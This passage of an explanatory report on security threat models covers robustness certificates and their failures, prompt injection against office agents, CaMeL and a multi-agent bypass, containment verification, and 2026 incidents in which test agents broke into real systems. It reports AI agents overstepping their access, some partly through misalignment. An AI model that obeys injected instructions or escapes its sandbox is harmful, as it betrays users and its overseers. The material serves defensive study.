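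A special kind of encryption makes the proof work, but the known versions need several messages back and forth and new keys for every message sent. A drone with a weak radio link might not manage that. When Damgård wrote, nobody knew whether ordinary encryption was also secure. He considered it legitimate to use ordinary encryption, provided the designers understand the extra risk.

Defending one property against a stronger attacker can also weaken another. Intel's SGX enclaves checked their memory for tampering, and a failed check locked the memory controller and stopped the entire computer. An attacker could therefore shut the machine down by flipping one bit with Rowhammer. A data centre can restart the machine, but a drone may fall if its only computer stops in flight. Gruss proposes memory that detects flipped bits and searches for the correct data, so that an attack slows the machine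 without stopping it.

Gruss also suggests splitting a threat model into attacks a system should withstand and threats nobody yet knows how to handle. This would reduce the moral hazard, because a designer who excluded physical access would have to list it as an unsolved threat. The drone's buyer could then judge whether thieves are a serious concern where it will fly.

### Attackers who improve

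UW PLSE argues that a system's proof has to change when the threats to its users change. Some parts of an attacker model go out of date faster than others. A Dolev–Yao proof covers every sequence of steps the model permits, so a cleverer attacker does not weaken it. Judgements about how much effort an attack takes are more easily outdated. For example, a drone company might leave its office network lightly defended because breaking in would take a skilled person days of work, and few skilled people would bother with a small company.

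AI systems are making that kind of work cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would, by its estimate, take a human expert about 14 hours. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026) compares models released over 18 months, each given a budget of 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run, with a larger budget, reached 22 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. An attacker model that describes only the attacker's expertise therefore omits the added capability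 an attacker can now buy by paying for more tokens.

In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that they could take over a well-defended company. The results are much better evidence about small, poorly defended networks, which are more like the simulation. The tests also measured what an AI system does when someone directs it to attack, not whether an agent would exceed its own permissions.

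For the drone company, the danger is that an attacker who takes over the office network may reach the ground station and send correctly authenticated commands from it. The proofs about the aircraft don't cover this case, which the HACMS guarantee excluded. How much the exclusion matters depends on how hard the ground station is to break into. An estimate of that difficulty from 2024 assumed attackers who didn't have the models that the institute tested in 2026, so an assessor should ask when it was last revised.

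## Checking a learned component: what a robustness certificate covers

The proofs in the earlier sections check a program or a protocol against a specification. A driverless car also contains a neural network that recognises pedestrians in camera images, and nobody has a full specification for that task. It would have to define which of all possible images show a pedestrian, and cover cases such as people in wheelchairs, people half hidden by parked cars and people on posters. Engineers cannot write such a specification, so they train the network on labelled examples.

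Researchers instead prove a narrower property, local robustness, about one image at a time. If x is an image and f(x) is the network's answer, local robustness means that for every image x′:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

The bars stand for distance, so the formula requires the network to give the same answer for every image within distance ε of x. A robustness certificate proves this for a particular image x. The attacker may know everything about the network but must keep the altered image within ε of x. The formula requires the answer to stay the same whether or not it is right, because it does not refer to what the image shows, such as a pedestrian.

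The usual measure is the L2 distance. An image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The L2 distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

‖x′ − x‖₂ = √((x′₁ − x₁)² + (x′₂ − x₂)² + …)

A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel across its full range, 100 pixels by about a tenth of the range each, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

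### Randomised smoothing

There are far too many images within ε to test them all, and in 2019 the methods that could settle the question exactly worked only on fairly small networks. Cohen and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which turns an existing network into a new classifier that is easier to certify. Others had proposed the technique, but with weaker guarantees. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
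2. Let the network label each copy.
3. Return the most common label.
4. Calculate from the size of its lead how far the image can move before another label could win.

Let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The certified radius is:

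R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the network labels noisy copies "pedestrian" with probability 0.9 and "no pedestrian" with probability 0.1. Then:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the vote cannot swing abruptly. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would lose votes fastest: one whose two labels meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. Even for this network, a change of size d leaves the winning label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the curve back into a probability. In the example, a change of 0.3 leaves "pedestrian" with at least 75% of the vote, and its lead can disappear only at 0.64. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, because this network matches them and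 would change its answer beyond that radius.

In practice, software has to estimate the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the most likely label and another 100,000 to calculate a cautious lower bound on its probability, pA. The program returned the label and a radius if the bound was above one half, and abstained otherwise. They accepted a 0.1% chance that the radius was too large. Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds. Choosing a label from 100 copies, without a radius, took 0.15 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 3 m in 0.15 seconds and 2.2 km in 110 seconds. The car could use the smoothed labels on the road, but engineers would have to compute certificates beforehand on test images, and those certificates would not cover the images the camera records later.

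An attacker can also exploit abstention. A change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to even, so that the fast procedure often returns no label. "No pedestrian" does not win, but the car still lacks an answer. The certificate therefore protects the label's integrity but not its availability. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

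### The case for certificates

Before certificates, researchers usually tested a defence against the attacks they knew. Others then found stronger attacks that defeated many of these defences, a cycle Cohen and colleagues call a "cat-and-mouse game". Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found the same problem in defences against patches, which are small printed patterns that make a network misread a scene. Most of these defences clean up the image before the network processes it, and an attacker who knew the network could defeat them with simple attacks.

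A certificate ends this cycle for changes smaller than its radius R, because it covers all of them, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Unlike the seL4 proofs, which depend on a model of the processor, the smoothing theorem needs no model of the network, because it holds for any network. It still assumes that the computer's arithmetic matches the mathematics and that the attacker's change is smaller than R.

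### Rounding errors

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every step. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to show that the results of a verifier called MIPVerify could be wrong. For a given image, MIPVerify is supposed either to prove that no permitted change alters the network's answer or to produce a change that does. Here a change was permitted if it altered no pixel value by more than a set limit, which is a different measure from L2.

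A robustness certificate can be false for some programs that run the certified network, because programs round numbers differently. Jia and Rinard darkened a test picture until the verifier could only just confirm that it was robust. They then had the verifier find the permitted image that came closest to changing the network's answer, and altered that image by random amounts of up to 0.0000002, looking for a version where rounding changed the answer. They tried this with 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs on five ways of running a network in PyTorch, a common software library. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that changed the answer, although the verifier had ruled this out. One fast method with larger rounding errors failed on 25 of the 32 photographs, while another method on the same graphics card failed on 6.

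Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found certificate violations around unaltered test pictures. They took an ordinary small network that reads digits, found altered images that changed its answer, and used a verifier to check whether the network was robust out to exactly the distance of each altered image from its original. The verifier wrongly confirmed robustness in 1,531 of 9,671 cases, about 16%. Some of these errors may come from the measurement, because they also computed the distances with rounded arithmetic, which can make a change look slightly smaller than it is. They checked this effect on simpler classifiers with random settings, where their attack succeeded about 50% of the time with the rounded measurement and about 5% with a strict one. A sound certificate would have allowed no successes.

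Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem. Jin and colleagues report that one can easily construct a classifier for which the attack still works after the radius is reduced by 0.1. They propose using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper limits guaranteed to contain the true value, and reporting the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on the random classifiers to zero. Jia and Rinard warn that such limits hold only for the calculation method the analyst assumed, so an assessor has to check that the car's computer uses that method.

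An attacker with a printed poster could hardly exploit these errors, because a camera that records 256 levels of brightness cannot register a change of 0.0000002. A dishonest supplier is a more realistic threat. Jia and Rinard designed a network with a weakness that the verifier misses because of rounding. A second verifier, CROWN, had been too conservative to certify any of the darkened digits, but it certified this network. Jia and Rinard then found inputs that changed the network's answer on all five programs. A carmaker that relies on such a check when accepting networks from outside could therefore accept a sabotaged one.

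### Valid certificates for wrong answers

A certificate can also be correct but misleading. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that changes a picture by much more than the certified radius, but smoothly. The method penalises changes that differ between neighbouring pixels or between colours, as well as large average shifts in any colour, so the result can look like the same scene in slightly different light. The attacker keeps adjusting the picture until most of its noisy copies receive the same wrong label. The smoothed classifier then returns that label with a certificate. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered picture of a black swan a "hook", and the certificate correctly guaranteed that every picture close to the altered one would get the same label.

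On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the altered pictures had larger certified radii on average than the originals at all four noise levels. With noise of 0.5, the altered pictures averaged 0.65 and the originals 0.47. Ghiasi and colleagues write that this was true of all their models, but their ImageNet figures support this only at the lowest noise level, where the difference was barely visible (0.31 against 0.30). With noise of 0.5, the altered ImageNet pictures averaged 0.38 and the originals 0.61. The ImageNet search covered only ten wrong labels to limit computation, so a longer search might have found larger radii.

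Ghiasi and colleagues showed that this problem extends beyond smoothing by attacking networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which tracks how far a limited change in the input can spread through each layer. For the smaller networks, at the larger of two limits on that change, about 33% of the attack pictures received a certificate for a wrong label, while about 28% of the natural pictures received one for the right label.

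Later defences have not removed the problem. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) confined the changes to the objects and regions that most influence the network's answer, which made the changes smaller and harder to notice. Their attack also worked against DensePure, which uses an image-generating model to remove noise from the copies before labelling them, although DensePure resisted better than the other defences they tried. Obtaining certificates for a wrong label of their choice was harder, but also possible.

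A large radius therefore does not show that the label is correct. In the extreme case, a network labels every image "no pedestrian". Because its output never changes, smoothing gives it the largest radius that the number of noisy copies allows, yet a car that relied on it would never brake for a pedestrian.

### When the distance does not fit

Even with exact arithmetic and a correct label, the attacker may make a change that the certificate does not cover. Suppose someone in the earlier example wears a coloured patch that occupies 20 by 20 pixels of the image and changes each colour value there by 0.5:

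number of changed values = 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200

L2 distance = √(1,200 × 0.5²) ≈ 17.3

This is 27 times the certified radius of 0.64, although the patch fills less than 1% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The network may still recognise the pedestrian, but the certificate gives no reason to expect it. Adding more noise would not solve the problem. With 100,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed about four times the noise level, so a radius of 17.3 would need a noise level above 4. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would hide the pedestrian.

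Changes in lighting cause the same problem without an attacker. If a passing cloud darkens every value in that image by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice, the L2 distance from the original is about 3.9, six times the certified radius.

A larger radius can also be wrong in principle. A distant pedestrian might cover 10 by 20 pixels and differ from the road behind by 0.1 in each colour channel. Erasing the pedestrian would change the image by only about 2.4 in L2 distance, so a certificate with a radius of 3 would prove that the network gives the same answer whether or not the pedestrian is there. An L2 limit wide enough for the patch or the cloud would also cover changes that ought to alter the answer, so no choice of ε makes this specification suitable for the car.

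Researchers can also certify a component against other sets of changes. Chiang and colleagues study certificates for patches, which they consider one of the most practical threats to real vision systems. Each certificate still covers only the changes it specifies. An attacker who sends false signals to the sensor, as in the lidar experiments, may produce changes that none of these certificates cover.

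### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Randomised smoothing is still one of the two leading approaches for L2 distance, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The other uses Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast their output can change. Suppose a network gives each image a score and answers "pedestrian" if the score is above zero. If the score can change by at most K for each unit of L2 distance, then an image with score s has a certified radius of:

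R = |s| ÷ K

This needs no noisy copies and leaves no 0.1% chance of error, but finding a small K is difficult. Multiplying the layers' separate limits gives a valid K, but often one much larger than necessary. Ten layers that can each double a difference give K = 1,024, even if no real image triggers all ten doublings. Designers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so that K stays at 1.

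Until recently, this restriction kept the networks small, mostly at 32 million parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, and they performed poorly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy on ImageNet (the share of test pictures with a correct and certified label) rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. Accuracy kept improving as the networks grew, whereas earlier designs soon stopped benefiting from size. To save time, the training method approximates the orthogonal matrices, then corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the data. Given what Jia and Rinard found, an assessor should ask whether the certificates allow for any error that remains.

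*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification almost ten times as fast. The method saves computation by treating the network as approximately linear near the image. Certifying an image took 110 seconds in 2019, so a tenfold speedup would still leave 11 seconds, although newer hardware would reduce that further.

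Certification also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In the 2019 experiments, the ImageNet classifier best suited to a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly and gave 49% a correct label certified to that radius. For the classifier best suited to a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. The larger radius needs more noise, which hides detail that the network uses. A carmaker that chose the second classifier would accept many more everyday mistakes in return for protection against somewhat larger changes, and the patch would still lie far outside the radius.

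### From one image to a control loop

The braking guarantee in the sensor example assumed that the car detects the obstacle. Certificates could support that assumption, but each one covers a single image, and the car takes many as it approaches a pedestrian. Braking or steering also changes the next image, so engineers cannot list them all in advance. A proof about the whole control loop would need the network to be right in every view the car can reach, and disturbances to stay within the certified distance in each.

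The survey by Li and colleagues includes a category called "neural regularity" for assumptions that limit how sharply a network's output can change. A Lipschitz certificate provides this kind of limit. Papers rarely state their assumptions about neural networks explicitly, and Li and colleagues ask researchers to be more precise about a network's design and behaviour. Without that detail, an engineer cannot tell whether a certificate for the network supports the guarantee for the vehicle.

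Each smoothing certificate has a small chance of overstating the certified radius, and these chances add up over many frames. If a future computer could certify every frame from a camera that takes 30 a second, with a 0.1% chance of error per frame, the chances could add up to 100% after 1,000 frames, or about 33 seconds. The certificates would then no longer jointly guarantee anything about the drive. Engineers can require a much smaller chance of error per frame, which Cohen and colleagues found reduces certified accuracy only slightly. Engineers can also design the braking system to tolerate a few wrong frames in a row, but an attacker's patch stays in view across frames, so the errors it causes may last longer than that.

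## Checking an AI agent: which limits hold whatever the model does

In an AI agent, a language model chooses the actions, whereas a camera network returns a label and other software decides how to act on it. A program called the agent framework sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model returns text that may contain a tool call, such as a mailbox search. The framework runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

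Suppose a drone-delivery company uses such an agent in its office to read customers' messages, look up delivery records, send emails and book flights. Nobody can fully specify the agent's correct behaviour, because employees may ask for anything in ordinary language and the right response depends on what they meant. Researchers who faced this problem with images proved that small changes to an image do not alter a network's answer. That property does not suit text, because adding the word "not" to a request is a small change that ought to alter the response. An assessor therefore has to look for limits that the software around the model enforces, whatever text the model produces.

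### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator never intended. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack indirect when the instructions are in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. A customer of the drone company could ask the company to leave a parcel by the shed and add an instruction to send him the day's delivery addresses. The model receives the employee's request and the customer's message as one stretch of text, and nothing reliably marks which part is a command and which is data. If the model follows the customer's instruction, the framework sends the addresses.

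The integrity property proved for seL4 does not prevent this. The company's policy lets customers write to the inbox and lets the agent send email, and both stay within those permissions. The customer never gains permission to send the company's email, yet he decides what it contains. A digital signature would not help, because the message does come from the customer. The helicopter's camera software also influenced the flight through a permitted channel, but it could supply only coordinates, which a geo-fence could check. A customer writing in ordinary language can ask for anything the agent can do.

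Developers can filter data before the model reads it, mark it as untrusted, or train the model to ignore instructions in it. These defences depend on how the model has learned to behave, so they give no hard guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack cases against each of five models with no protection outside the model. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Flash Lite's low rate may not reflect good judgement, because it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks and may often have failed at the attacker's task too.

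The 949 failed attacks on GPT-5.5 are an impressive result, but they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages could expect about four successes. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large red-team exercise, attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded against every frontier model included.

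### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to enforce a limit outside the model. It builds on a proposal by Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models. One plans and never sees untrusted data, while the other reads untrusted data and has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
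2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables whose contents the privileged model does not see.
3. Where the plan needs someone to make sense of a text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which.
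5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function inspects the tags and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the insurer's address in the company's messages and send the insurer yesterday's flight log. The plan has three steps: read the messages, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the log to it. An instruction hidden in a message cannot add a fourth step, because the privileged model wrote the plan before anyone opened the messages. If q is the employee's request, and d and d′ are any two sets of untrusted data, then, leaving aside random variation in the model's output:

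plan(q, d) = plan(q, d′)

The requirement that untrusted data must not affect the plan has the same form as noninterference, and Peters-Gill and colleagues call it control-flow integrity. Data can still determine which branch the interpreter follows, but only among branches already in the plan.

Fixing the plan does not protect the values in it. A forged message could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the interpreter would then send the flight log there in the third step. The tags are meant to prevent this by marking the address as coming from an untrusted source, so that a policy can refuse to send the log to it. The same policy would refuse a genuine address from the inbox, since it carries the same tag. The employee would have to type the address or take it from a source the company trusts.

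CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest and that the tools classed as trusted return trustworthy results. It also depends on the interpreter and the people who write the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues mention that CaMeL's designers listed its lack of formal treatment as a limitation. An assessor should therefore treat the argument above as sound reasoning about the design of software that nobody has proved correct, much like the argument about authenticated commands on the HACMS quadcopter.

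### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, while keeping task performance comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues later found a larger loss in performance when they gave 112 industrial tasks to systems in which one agent delegates work to four others. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

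Much of the difficulty comes from planning without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can look at a delivery record and then decide how to extract the date. CaMeL's privileged model has to write that step before seeing the record, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of what each tool returns. CaMeL cannot handle some requests at all. If an employee asks the agent to do whatever the airport's latest notice requires, the notice has to determine the agent's actions, which CaMeL prevents.

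These tests used CaMeL without any policies on data, so the 21.6 points don't include the effect of refused tool calls. Nikolaou and colleagues did use policies, in 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, CaMeL completed 49 of them, and at least 17 of the others failed because a policy blocked them. The researchers did not run the same model without CaMeL, so the figures do not show how many tasks it would otherwise have completed. Because policies can block harmless tasks, a company has to test them on its own work before it can tell whether employees will put up with them.

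### Secure agents in an insecure system

A company may give one agent access to its database, another access to its email and a third the job of coordinating them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system, with CaMeL protecting each agent, and still made it send private data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put database text containing an attacker's instruction into its request to the messaging agent. CaMeL treats a request as trusted, so the messaging agent's privileged model read the instruction and wrote it into its plan. The system carried out the attacker's instruction even though each agent followed a plan based on a request it had received as trusted.

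They also proved that any system has this weakness if it has at least two agents and one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data. They assume that a user can ask any agent to pass one tool's output to another tool or agent. If the agent with the untrusted data has a subordinate, some request will make it put that data into the subordinate's instructions. If it has only a superior, the superior can receive the data and include it in a second request to the same agent. In both cases untrusted data determine a plan, so control-flow integrity fails.

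The repaired design, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. On AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases across the five models without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and in none with multi-CaMeL. In the industrial tests, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

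The researchers enabled no data policies, so the 0.0% is evidence only about attacks that need an extra or altered step. It gives no assurance about an attacker who only wants a different address in a step the user requested. Anyone assessing a system with several agents should trace every instruction an agent receives back to its source, because certifying each agent separately would not have revealed this attack.

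### Containment verification

CaMeL assumes that the privileged model will write a sensible plan. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) drops that assumption and proves a property of the framework that holds for any model, including a hostile one. The seL4 integrity proof similarly covers a component regardless of what code it runs.

The framework first needs a fixed list of action types, such as "read this file" or "call this tool". In the proof, the language model is a procedure with no content that may return any action of those types at any step. Verification researchers call this a havoc oracle. The framework turns each action into an event, meaning an effect on the outside world, or rejects it and produces no effect. A policy Π states which events are acceptable, given the state s before the step, the action a, the event e and the state s′ afterwards. The aim is to show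 that every step satisfies:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

The theorem concerns two descriptions of the framework. M is an abstract model of safe behaviour, and I is a more detailed model of how the framework operates. I refines M if three conditions hold. The two start in matching states. For every step that I can take, M can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching final state. And whenever M's step satisfies its policy, so does the matching step of I. The theorem then states that, for every possible sequence of actions:

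(M satisfies Π_M) ∧ (I refines M) ⇒ (I satisfies Π_I)

The proof follows an arbitrary run of I. The run's initial state matches one in M, and by the second condition, each step of I has a matching step in M. Every step of M satisfies the policy because M is safe for all sequences of actions, so by the third condition, every step of I satisfies it too. The theorem therefore covers any cleverer sequence of actions that a more capable model might choose.

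Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small agent framework, with four types of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only listed tools and take only a limited number of steps. If the drone company's agent used such a framework and a customer's message led the model to request the payroll file, the framework would reject the request because the file is outside the folder.

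Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny, a verification tool, checked them. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two example agents. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. When they sent the finished software a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. These tests measured enforcement, not how many useful tasks an agent can complete within such limits. How much usefulness an agent loses depends on the list of permitted actions, since it cannot do anything the list leaves out.

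### Ways around the proved boundary

The theorem protects the outside world only if every effect the agent can have passes through the verified framework, a condition Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity". If the agent can also reach the network through another library, the proof does not cover those effects, just as the proof about authenticated commands did not cover the quadcopter's separate hobby radio. Very general tools cause the same problem inside the framework. Many agents have a tool that runs any command on the computer. A policy can permit or forbid that tool, but if it permits the tool, the proof does not cover what the commands do. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that such a tool "collapses the guarantee" and recommend adding sandboxes, which confine a program at the operating-system level.

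The theorem also covers only I, a state machine, not the Python program that runs. Dafny translates the verified source into Python. Users have to trust that translator, the code that converts the model's text into typed actions, and a small piece of connecting code. The state machine leaves out timing, side channels, hardware and programs that run at the same time. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in connecting code of this kind. Their study included IronFleet, whose style of proof Moon and Varshney adopted. An assessor should test the connecting code with malformed model output and confirm that the agent runs the translated version rather than the original PocketFlow.

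A proof can also succeed because its safety condition is empty. The condition on files has this form:

for every path p in the record of files read, p is inside the folder

If the framework never writes anything in that record, the condition is true even while the agent reads files all over the disk. This happened in one of Moon and Varshney's experiments, where the standard specification template had no field for an important effect of one example agent. When the language model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the nearest field blank, and the condition about that field became true because there was nothing to check.

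Moon and Varshney used three safeguards against weak specifications: the specification had to pass Dafny's basic checks, the proof had to fail when they removed its main content, and it had to fail when they inserted a plausible mistake. The faulty specification passed all three because the safeguards tested a different part of the proof. Hiding the code from the model that writes the specification avoided the blank field in this case, but Moon and Varshney also call for a check that every safety condition has something to apply to. A person can do a simple version of this check by having the agent read one permitted file, then looking for that file in the record.

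### Harm from permitted actions

An agent can also do damage without breaking any rule. Suppose the drone company's policy lets the agent look up delivery records and email customers. The agent needs both permissions to tell people when their parcels will arrive, but it could also use them to send one customer another's address and the hours when nobody is home. It could also book hundreds of permitted flights until no drones are left for real orders. Moon and Varshney note that a deployed system can fail because its policy doesn't capture what people intended, and their theorem provides no way to detect this.

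Policies can rule out harmful combinations of actions that somebody has foreseen. Moon and Varshney's policy can refer to the state, so it could forbid the agent from emailing anyone but the recipient once it has opened a delivery record. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with rules about the order of actions, such as requiring a person's approval before a computer is disconnected. A model checker tests the whole plan against these rules before any tool runs. In one experiment it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL could not naturally express, so the result shows what the extension adds, but not how often either system would fail in use.

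One of those plans was unsafe because it never disconnected a compromised computer. Limits on actions usually forbid an agent from doing something, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them. A company that depends on its agent to warn pilots of closed airspace needs a rule that the agent must eventually send the warning. That rule is closer to an availability requirement than an integrity requirement.

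The content of a permitted message is harder to control. If the agent tells an employee that a flight path is clear when it isn't, the employee may send the drone. CaMeL does not prevent a planted message from influencing the quarantined model's summaries, and Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness from their guarantee because a rule about types of action can't be used to check whether a message is true. Proposed proofs about an AI's effects on the world are meant to cover such cases, but they require a model of that world.

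### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, agents under test at two AI companies broke into real systems:

- According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after OpenAI had wrongly assumed that a test environment relying on a shared internal service was isolated.
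- METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour in that incident, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, which contradicted the assumption that agents in separate environments could not communicate.
- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations because Anthropic and its testing partner wrongly assumed that the test machines had no internet access.

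Anthropic's assumption that its models had no internet access was about the environment, so the operators could have checked it by inspecting the network connections. Watching the agents would have been a much slower way to discover the mistake, because Anthropic found the incidents in only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The models' instructions also said they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning the models often treated real systems as part of the exercise.

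OpenAI had tested its environment before the incident, so inspecting the settings might not have been enough. But OpenAI had evidence that the assumption was false weeks before the attack on Hugging Face in July. It acknowledges that an internal team observed unauthorised internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

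The companies explain their incidents differently. OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour partly to misalignment: the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not want. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models were doing an exercise that asked them to attack a target. When signs emerged that the targets were real, one model continued, another concluded again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

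This disagreement matters for training future models, but less for guaranteeing isolation. Both organisations needed test environments that stayed closed whether a model was misaligned, mistaken or obedient. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. That would make an incident much less likely, but the remaining risk still depends on the model.

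The incidents are weak evidence about how often ordinary agents attack other systems, because the models were working on hacking exercises without the full safeguards that the companies apply to released products. Independent evidence is also limited because, according to Greenblatt, METR and Redwood mainly examined one week of activity and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. However, The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, not just these two, and wants independent investigations into the causes of the most serious ones.

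Later reviews had not filled these gaps by early November. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published in October and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says Anthropic made no redactions. In November METR published a longer study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. That study is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

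### When the system is the attacker

Most attacker models place the attacker outside the system or in a component that an outsider has taken over. The 2026 incidents involved no outsider; the companies had started the agents themselves and given them computers to work on. A threat model for an agent therefore has to treat the agent itself as a possible attacker, with whatever hacking skill its underlying model has.

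*AI Security Priorities* includes this case under "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced AI system attacks the infrastructure that runs it. The experts it consulted ranked threat models for such attacks fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. They ranked detailed permissions for agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Several of the agenda's writers work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI companies and was Anthropic's partner in the tests that went wrong. But RAND, the research institute that co-produced the agenda, had independent reviewers check for bias, and the incidents make the priority reasonable.

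Containment verification assumes a hostile model, but it would probably not have been enough on its own in these tests. An agent that has to demonstrate hacking skills needs to run arbitrary commands, so its framework cannot limit it to a short list of harmless actions. The boundary then has to be set further out, by isolating the computer and its network. Everything that enforces this isolation belongs to the trusted computing base, including any service the test machines share with the rest of the company. A service that two agents can both read from and write to is also a possible channel between them, as a shared cache is between two partitions.

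The drone company can protect itself more easily, because its office agent does not need to run arbitrary commands. It can assume that an attacker controls the agent, as the HACMS engineers did with the camera's virtual machine when they gave the red team full control of it. It can then ask what the attacker could do with each tool in combination with the others. If the attacker could do unacceptable damage by booking flights, the company can require an employee to approve each booking on a screen that the agent cannot alter. The drone's own software should still enforce the geo-fence, so that a booking the employee approves by mistake cannot send the aircraft outside its permitted area.

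## Asking whether the assumptions can ever be complete

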